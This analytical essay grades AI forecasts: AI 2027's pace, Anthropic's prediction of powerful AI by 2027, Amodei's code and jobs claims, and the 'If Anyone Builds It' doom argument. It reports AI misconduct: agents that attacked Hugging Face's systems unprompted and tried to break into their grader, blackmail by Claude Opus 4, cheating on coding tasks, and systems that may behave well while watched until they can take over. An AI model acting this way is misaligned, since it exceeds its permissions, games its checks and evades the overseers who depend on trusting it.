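The valuation grade shows roughly how this works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later, while OpenAI took about six months to reach that value. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a pace of 42% of the scenario's, close to the 44% that Lifland later reported. The result depends on the grading date, because a company's official valuation changes only when it sells shares. If the graders had divided by the nine months to the end of December, when OpenAI was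 still at $500 billion, the pace would have been 28%.

The grade also depends on which version of the prediction is used. One metric was the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on this metric was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but 66% when compared with the curve on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

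Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central to the pace of AI than direct measures of capability. To combine the paces, they therefore averaged within categories first and then across categories. This gave results between 58% and 66%, and they settled on roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reported both higher figures but preferred the method that lowered their own grade. That method probably also gave a truer picture, because if the seven predictions about computing power had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only 53%.

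In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as the working figure, up from 65% in the earlier grading. Part of the rise was real, since revenue had grown quickly in the meantime. But the rise does not cleanly measure acceleration, because the two grades cover different predictions. The new grade excludes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, on which it had mostly done well. It also leaves out China's computing power for lack of data. The AI Futures Project had published no further grading by early October.

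The authors judged most of their verbal predictions for 2025 to be on pace, but these grades are weaker evidence. They admit that some of the predictions were already true in April 2025. A reader of the AI Futures Project's February grading objected to the bioweapons grade because it relied on Anthropic having raised its safety level, when Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the higher level. Some predictions were also clearly wrong. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, and by August 2026 the authors had seen no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects.

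*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, found the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and reality only about a month behind. A month's delay less than half a year after publication means progress at about 80% of the predicted pace, which is closer to 65% than "a month behind" may sound. The mid-2025 predictions were also not very hard to make, because they looked only from April to August.

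### From a pace to a date

The calculation that turns a pace into a date assumes that events follow the scenario but take longer by a constant factor. The clock starts in April 2025, written as 2025.25. The milestone in the August calculation is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation places this milestone at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 1.75 years after the clock starts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it takes 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years and arrives at 2027.58, or about the end of July 2027.

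The same formula works for superintelligence, which comes 2.75 years after the start:

| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | End of July 2027 | End of November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | End of February 2028 | End of October 2029 |
| 17% | July 2035 | June 2041 |

The dates are approximate. The scenario's superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, arrives in March 2027. Starting from that date would add about three months at a 75% pace. The constant factor is also doubtful, because in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for this, they moved the takeoff (the period from full coding automation to superintelligence) from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

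### Disputed grades

The last row of the table uses the pace that the authors themselves reported for "AI software R&D uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because in the scenario AI research accelerates itself. On this view, the 65% average mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres.

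Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that 17% was misleadingly low. After they published AI 2027, the research organisation METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that uplift in early 2025 had been smaller than they had thought. But they compared their new estimate of current uplift with their original estimate of the starting level, which they now thought was too high.

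As an invented example, suppose they had believed that uplift was 1.30 in April 2025 and would reach 1.50 by December, but later decided that it had really gone from 1.13 to 1.33. Uplift would have risen by 0.20, exactly as predicted. But a grade that starts from 1.30 counts only the last 0.03 of that rise, or 15% of the predicted amount. A pace of 15% would put the Automated Coder at the end of 2036, whereas uplift that rises on schedule from the lower starting point stays about seven months late.

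Kokotajlo and Lifland were right that uplift had not been growing at a sixth of the predicted rate, though Lifland confused matters by calling the pace "17% slower" than predicted. Second Thoughts still had a point, because a grade averaged over many metrics can look good even when the metric that drives the scenario lags. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the lag is real, but nobody knows how large it is. A later METR study found uplift by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees' estimates averaged a factor of 4.

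The dispute about revenue and valuation was easier to settle. Second Thoughts had reported revenue at 80% of the prediction, but this was the average of the grades for revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%. By the time of the exchange, Lifland thought valuation was also about on trend, based on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies. One reader accepted only official valuations, which still put the leading company below $1 trillion. The scenario has no resolution criterion for choosing between the two measures. The predicted valuation for the end of 2026 also differs between the February grading, which gives $2.5 trillion, and Lifland's comment, which gives $3 trillion.

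Kokotajlo considers revenue fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. Revenue does show that customers find AI worth paying for, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's August update pointed out that it can also grow through wider adoption and generous financing, even if capability doesn't improve.

### Which results would count against the theory

The formula gives a date for any positive pace, so no grade, however low, can refute the theory behind the scenario. At a pace of 10%, the formula puts the Automated Coder in late 2042, and someone who believed in AI 2027 could wait until then. The scenario as written, however, will be wrong if 2027 ends without superintelligence.

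The authors' method does include a test the theory could fail. Before estimating a pace, they check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". They have not specified what a different direction would look like, but the scenario suggests some answers. In it, AI takes over coding, this greatly accelerates AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. If every metric were late by a similar factor, or if data centres took longer to build, only the date would be wrong. If benchmark scores kept rising for years while uplift stayed flat, the first link in this chain would be in doubt. And if a company handed all its coding to AI and its research were no faster two or three years later, the theory would be wrong even if the coding milestone had arrived on time.

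The predictions for 2025 and 2026 are poor tests of these links. One commenter at Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which things continue fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which they then change massively, and noted that the first does not imply the second. The blog argued that people who expect explosive AI progress and people with more cautious views would make much the same predictions until very strong AI exists. Lifland disagreed and expects a good deal of evidence before then, though he thinks it will take care to interpret.

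A survey of forecasts for 2025 supports the blog on this point, at least for benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed them with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. They were furthest off on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

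About half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They scored only very slightly worse than those who expected this later. Correct forecasts of next year's benchmarks are therefore about equally likely from either group (a likelihood ratio close to 1). But the survey included few thorough sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

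The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases in OpenAI's own risk ratings, all of which happened. Their Brier score on these was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three forecasts are too few to show much about their accuracy.

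Outsiders have graded another prominent forecast by giving verdicts on its claims instead of measuring the pace of progress. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Nathan Delisle audited its figures a year later and found that computing power and algorithms were improving at roughly the rate Aschenbrenner had assumed. Jamie Harris reviewed the full range of claims in March 2026. A third scorecard, from mid-2026, lists three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It marks as wrong the prediction that open-source AI would fade, because open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The scorecard was drafted with a good deal of help from an AI system, but it lists what would change each verdict. For example, the open-source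 prediction would return to "open" if the gap exceeded 18 months for two consecutive generations of models.

Grading each prediction as right or wrong would be harsher on AI 2027. Its predictions about the SWE-bench score, the $500 billion valuation by June 2025, OpenBrain's lead and the consolidation in China would be wrong, and its revenue prediction for 2025 would be right. This kind of grading doesn't show how narrowly a prediction missed, which matters for the valuation because OpenAI reached it only four months late. But "AGI by 2027" will have to be graded yes or no when 2027 ends.

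### Updating or rescuing

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about what its authors believed. Lifland explained in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly the single most likely year (the mode) for a superhuman coder to arrive. The median, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, was later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030 because the remaining probability is spread over decades. The forecasts that accompanied the scenario had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, and only the 2030 forecast, Lifland's, came from one of the scenario's authors. The critic Lifland was answering thought the title unwise because, by the authors' own beliefs, their warning would probably be "falsified immediately before it is needed".

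During 2025 the forecasts moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected research to accelerate less before that point. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Several newspapers reported a large retreat. In January 2026 the forecasters complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with new medians. They admitted that they had not displayed the old medians very prominently.

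The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. Most of the stated reasons were measurements. New models had continued the fast growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and the update shortened the estimated doubling time for that length from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

One reason Kokotajlo moved his median was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year. The shorter requirement takes about 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which saves about six months at his new rate. So his impression of the model may account for roughly a third of the year and a half by which his median moved. He could be right, but other people cannot check an impression as they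 can a measurement.

Forecasters can update on evidence, letting results move the forecast in either direction and saying beforehand which results matter, or they can rescue a claim by finding a reason after each disappointment why it did not count. The AI 2027 forecasters have mostly updated. Their dates moved in both directions within a year. In February 2026 they listed the evidence they would watch, including uplift studies and company revenues, and one of them gave much the same list when a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked what would change the forecast. In August they added measures of uplift and revenue to their model.

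AI 2027's largest error was its prediction of how many Americans would regard AI as an important problem, and here its authors came closer to explaining away a failed prediction. In August they wondered whether they should have chosen another measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader replied that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, which came from the sort of people who care about AI. One author agreed that others should also trust the survey more. He added that public awareness does not affect the speed of AI progress, so perhaps it should never have been counted in the pace. That is a good argument, but it would have been more convincing before the prediction failed. The authors did keep the metric, although dropping it would have made their dates earlier.

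A change to what the authors forecast may matter more. Since August, the dates have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the authors had already assumed this, but the published material had implied the opposite, so the change removes an ambiguity. But if a government or a company now slows development, the forecast can't be tested. To keep the condition from excusing any missed date, the authors would have to state what counts as a slowdown and how many months of delay it can explain.

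Kokotajlo also drew confidence in August because three methods, based on task length, uplift and revenue, gave him similar dates, and the 75% pace roughly agreed with them. This is weaker support than four independent results would be, because he guessed the inputs to the first three himself and the pace rests partly on the same metrics. The authors acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree about the Automated Coder despite the evidence. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the largest source of this disagreement, apart from the model itself, was probably a "pure vibes-level difference".

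The uplift method at least makes predictions that could soon be proved wrong. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Before then, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November.

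The date depends heavily on the current uplift. If uplift is 4, as in Anthropic's survey, the same calculation gives September 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible figure, the calculation gives the spring of 2030. An uplift still near 2 in the middle of 2027 would be strong evidence against his trend. For this to be a test, he would have to choose now which study or survey will measure uplift.

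## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

A month before AI 2027 appeared, an AI company gave the US government a forecast with an even nearer date. The company was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose chief executive and co-founder is Dario Amodei. The White House had asked for advice on its plans for AI, and in its submission of 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It listed four properties of such a system:

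1. Its intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
2. It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
3. It can reason by itself through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed, as a highly capable employee would.
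4. It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic used stronger words when it announced the submission on its website: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this view to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he had written only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The announcement's forecast will be wrong if early 2027 passes without powerful AI, but no such deadline can disprove the essay's claim, just as none can disprove a forecast of "soon".

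In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out what would show Anthropic's forecast to be false. He inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could do three things with almost no human help: AI research, the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar work. If AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast clearly false. He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic was giving it about 50%.

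The forecast's failure would be weaker evidence about Anthropic's judgement than its success. Suppose a reader trusts the 50% view and the 6% view equally. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027, the reader's confidence in Anthropic's view should drop from 50% to about 35%, since a 50% forecast fails half the time. If it does arrive, that confidence should rise to about 89%.

### The four properties in autumn 2026

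Anthropic specified no test for the first property, and Nobel laureates are an odd standard, since there is no Nobel Prize in computer science, mathematics or engineering. The best evidence that AI has the property comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, took this as a sign of how far the two leading companies had pulled ahead. If the proof holds, few living mathematicians have done anything comparable, but the property requires such ability in most disciplines. According to gentic.news's summary of figures Anthropic published in June, Claude chose a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of the research decisions compared. People were still better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon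 an approach. The property is therefore plausibly met in mathematics but unproven across most disciplines.

AI systems had partly met the second property before Anthropic made the forecast. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could move a cursor, click and type. Amodei's 2024 essay sets a much higher standard, requiring the system to do everything these interfaces allow with more skill than the most capable humans. Checking that would require comparing the system with the best people at each kind of work, and Anthropic proposed no such comparison.

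The third property is the closest to measurable because it mentions lengths of time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the result meets "hours" and arguably "days", but it doesn't establish "weeks". Employers would also expect a highly capable employee to complete more than half of their two-day assignments. Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use Claude found that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, though the data came from November 2025 and newer models do better.

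AI agents have shown plenty of persistence since then, but they have not always asked first the way an employee would. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they also tried to break into the program that graded them.

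The fourth property is easy to meet if any digital control of equipment counts. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots, and the resulting system, Coscientist, planned and ran chemical reactions. If the property means running a laboratory or factory as well as skilled staff do, it is much harder to meet, and Anthropic gave no measure of it. Anthropic can hardly have meant the easy readings, because it described powerful AI as a major advance on the systems of 2025.

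Greenblatt's first test, whether AI can do AI research almost alone, is clearer, and by Amodei's own account AI has not yet passed it. He wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but could become capable of it "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic chose the categories, supplied the data and used its own models to make the ratings. The index would be too high if those models rated Claude's work too generously, and outsiders cannot rerun the ratings to check.

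In November, METR provided a more independent figure, finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is well above what Greenblatt expected. A year earlier, he wrote for Redwood Research that even engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He also extrapolated METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to 16 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude reached that length by June.

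AI progress may still be too slow to meet Anthropic's forecast. Greenblatt reconstructed the path Anthropic would need to follow for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, with AI doing virtually all research engineering by December 2026 and all AI research by February 2027. An index of 26% in August and Amodei's statement at the end of November make the February milestone look unlikely, but progress has sped up since the summer, so it seems less far-fetched than it did in 2025.

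### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In the same month as the submission, Amodei made a prediction with a much shorter deadline. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. He did not specify which code he meant or how to count it.

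| Code counted | Evidence | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code | By June 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made 4.5% of updates | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic's own code | Probably more than half in autumn 2025, and over 80% in May 2026 | Probably not |
| Scripts that Anthropic staff use once and discard | A larger share than of permanent code in autumn 2025 | Possibly |

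The GitHub figure, from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), understates AI's share because it leaves out other companies' tools and any unlabelled code that programmers copied from an AI. But this omitted code would have to make up nearly all other updates for the prediction to be true of public code. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% figure had already come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later figure of just over 80%, unless he was counting something different. Press accounts of the June paper also differ, with The Decoder's headline putting Claude's share at over 90%.

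Different meanings of "write" can account for differences of this size. Suppose an AI produces 2,000 lines of code for a programmer, who keeps 400, rewrites 100 of those and adds 100 lines of her own. The AI wrote 91% of all the lines produced, including her rewrites. It drafted 80% of the 500 lines in the finished program, and 60% of the 500 remain exactly as it wrote them. All three percentages are correct, but only the first would fulfil the prediction.

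None of them measures how much more the programmer gets done. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster with Claude, although it was already writing much of their code. The figure comes from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's description of the model's abilities and risks. The gap is unsurprising because writing code is only part of a programmer's job. If it takes 40% of her time and AI reduces that to nothing, work that took 100 hours still takes 60, so her output rises by about two thirds. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic had run into it by June 2026, when human review of code had become the new bottleneck.

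Amodei had allowed for this in his original statement, saying that programmers would still specify the program, make the main design decisions and judge whether it was secure. His prediction was narrower than many listeners supposed. On the ordinary reading, it had also not come true by its deadline, though the share of AI-written code at Anthropic then rose quickly.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up. That estimate needs checking against measured work, because programmers in METR's trial believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

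### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the prediction about jobs in January 2026 with the same time frame, which moves the latest date to January 2031.

The unemployment figure is easy to test. If US unemployment stays below 10% through May 2030, that part of the warning will have failed, assuming "could" meant that he thought it likely. The part about jobs is harder to test because official statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs. Researchers would have to choose a substitute, such as the number of people under 26 in office occupations, and decide whether jobs that firms never created count as eliminated.

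The two parts also differ greatly in size. About 14 million Americans aged 20 to 24 have jobs of any kind, in a labour force of about 170 million. If half of these young workers lost their jobs and kept looking for work, unemployment would rise by about four percentage points, from 4.2% in May 2025 to a little over 8%. Unemployment of 10–20% would require heavy job losses among older workers too, so the warning about entry-level jobs could come true without unemployment reaching that range.

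The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In August 2026 they put the shortfall at 19%, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

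Critics reply that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so young programmers would have struggled even without AI. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, which rules out general trouble at a firm but does not fully rule out that firms cut software projects first when borrowing became expensive. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations across the US economy had not changed much faster since ChatGPT appeared than it did as computers and the internet spread. Both findings can be right, because young people in occupations exposed to AI are too small a group to shift the national figures much.

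The 19% shortfall is relative to a comparison group, so even if AI caused all of it, 19% of the exposed jobs would not necessarily have disappeared. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, a relative decline of 19% would mean that about 11% of the exposed jobs had gone. The evidence so far fits the early part of Amodei's warning, but it also fits a much milder decline that levels off well before half the jobs are gone.

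Amodei's wording has since softened. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he sees "a decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and lasting job losses despite efforts to prevent them. He also says he issued his warnings so that governments and firms could adapt. If the losses never come, he could credit governments and firms for heeding him, so it matters whether anyone adopts the measures he recommends, such as tax incentives for keeping staff.

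### The forecaster's interests

Anthropic benefits when people believe that powerful AI is near. In the submission containing the forecast, it asked the government for tighter controls on exports of AI chips, 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI assistance wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video. These requests are reasonable if the forecast is right, and most would help Anthropic even if it is wrong. The company also went public in November 2026, and investors will pay more for its shares if they expect it to build powerful AI, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", than if they see it as an ordinary software firm.

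Some readers therefore dismissed Amodei's September call to slow AI development as marketing for the share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the same tension more cautiously. But Anthropic has delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models, which are expensive steps to take for marketing. Warning that a product may put people out of work is also an unusual way to sell it, although the warning does signal to employers that the product is capable.

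Anthropic's interest in the forecast makes it weaker evidence, though not false, because the company might have published much the same prediction whatever its private data showed. The data would be more informative, but Anthropic decides which to release. It also defined "powerful AI" without measurements, so it could announce that its next model qualifies or falls just short, and nobody could prove it wrong. Anthropic did not promise that powerful AI would be on sale by early 2027, so a system could meet the definition inside the company while the public used something weaker.

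Outside inspection could reduce the problem. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's finding about the speed of improvement followed within weeks. Anthropic could go further and ask METR to judge on 1 July 2027 whether its best system can carry on AI research almost without human help, using a test that both publish beforehand. Without such an agreement, the verdict will probably depend on which version of the forecast people remember:

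| Stated | Forecast of powerful AI | Period implied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Could come as early as 2026, but might take much longer | From 2026, with no end |
| March 2025, submission | Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | From late 2026, with no end |
| March 2025, announcement | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Until mid-2027 at the latest |
| March 2025, interview | Two, three or maybe four years away, with 70–80% confidence | March 2027 to March 2029 |
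| January 2026 | Perhaps as soon as one to two years away | From January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Likely if AI keeps improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

The middle of the forecast's range was about January 2027 at the time of the announcement and had slipped eleven months, to about December 2027, by June 2026. That is still three months earlier than the middle value given in the interview, March 2028. The submission also includes the sentence "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which sets a firm deadline of January 2029.

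The January 2026 forecast was also conditional. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continued, "which is not certain". By September he thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

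Anthropic is now slowing its own work, which could become an excuse if powerful AI doesn't arrive by the forecast date. It has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Together these delays add about eight weeks to one generation of models. They could explain powerful AI arriving in September 2027 instead of July, but a delay until 2029 would need another explanation or a much longer pause.

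## The prediction that superintelligent AI would kill everyone

Unlike Anthropic's forecast of when powerful AI should arrive, the best-known prediction of what a superintelligence would do to people has no date. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human will die. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters about the book is whether this claim is correct.

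Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built one. They do not say when that will happen or claim that today's chatbots will kill everyone, and they think an AI could kill people without hating them.

### Why good behaviour would prove little

Developers train an AI system by gradient descent, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside it in small steps so that its outputs score better, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this leaves the system with preferences that happened to earn good scores in training, and that such preferences would almost never match our own. They compare the process to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it would have been hard to predict from this that their descendants would love ice cream. They think an AI's preferences would likewise diverge from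 its developers' wishes once it had the power to satisfy those preferences in new ways, and that everyone would die as a side effect.

They do not claim to know how this would happen. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes a passage in which they compare their forecast to predictions in physics, where people often cannot calculate which path a system will take but know where almost all paths lead. For example, a drop of ink in a glass of water will spread evenly, though nobody can predict its swirls. Quirk likes this approach but objects that it implies the confidence of a natural law. Predicting only the end point also makes the forecast harder to check, because it gives readers little to observe before then.

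Millions of people use chatbots every day and find them friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence that the chatbots' goals are good for people, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly and many different goals could lead a system to act that way. Friendliness could be about as uninformative as fluent prose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot would seem friendly with probability 0.99 if its goals were good for people and 0.95 if they were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so an observer who was 50% confident that its goals were good would become only 51% confident after seeing it act friendly.

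Their other reason is the gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so engineers can test their ideas and survive the failures. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so methods tested only on weaker systems must work the first time. S.K., who wrote a point-by-point defence of the book, adds that present systems probably notice when someone is testing them, and that a system which knew it could not take over might not try. If so, systems with deadly goals could behave like systems with harmless ones until the gap.

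### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, so they have an interest in Yudkowsky and Soares's book being wrong, but their argument doesn't depend on that. They ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems, rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof, and complain that the book offers parables about aliens and an imaginary AI company instead of experiments. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would make capable language models behave in a friendly way, and later said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

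The prediction is technically falsifiable, since it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive 20 years later. But nobody can test this without taking the risk that the prediction describes, so the serious objection is that the theory rules out nothing anyone could observe before a superintelligence is built.

In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) reports that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast is poor evidence about AI but better evidence about how much to trust Yudkowsky's confidence.

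Barnett and colleagues compare distrusting friendly chatbots to suspecting, without specific evidence, that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The comparison works because people already know that very few office workers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the goals of superintelligences, and chatbots are trained to be friendly, whereas nobody trained the colleague to hand out cookies. Still, the example exposes a weakness in the book's argument. Even if most possible goals are deadly, training may not be equally likely to produce all of them, just as most printed pages make sense even though most possible strings of letters are nonsense.

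The comparison to evolution is also disputed. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too. One reader replied that developers do not choose these adjustments one by one, because a simple scoring rule determines them all, and that such a rule would easily fit into DNA. Researchers could test this part of the dispute by training current systems towards a goal, putting them in unfamiliar situations and measuring how often they still pursue it.

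In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases from existing AI systems that they say fit a theory of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, chatbots that drove users into delusion, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and all too human. S.K. counters that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is not humanlike. Neither side specified beforehand which behaviours would count as alien, and a system that learned from human writing would probably express any drive in human terms, so the cases provide little evidence for either reading over the other.

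Cheating on coding tasks, also on the list, is especially weak evidence because researchers had seen similar behaviour long before. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues cited a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles, because its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

If misbehaviour by weaker systems supports the theory, good behaviour must count against it. Suppose cases like these six had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025 if the theory is true, and a 60% chance if its rivals are. Their appearance then favours the theory by 1.5 to 1, but their absence would have favoured the rivals by 4 to 1 (40% to 10%). Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot cite the list and also hold that the behaviour of weaker systems is irrelevant. Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because they call the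 theory untestable but also think it would most naturally predict murderous plots, which users rarely if ever catch. If the theory does predict such plots, it is testable and has failed a test.

### How far the defence succeeds

If nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, that does not make it false. Nobody can test its denial either, and the two cannot both be false. But this does not support the claim. Readers can judge its probability only from the arguments, which are too disputed to justify the near-certainty with which Yudkowsky and Soares write.

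A much lower probability would still matter. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple gives a range of estimates starting at 5%, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out that even 5% exceeds some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

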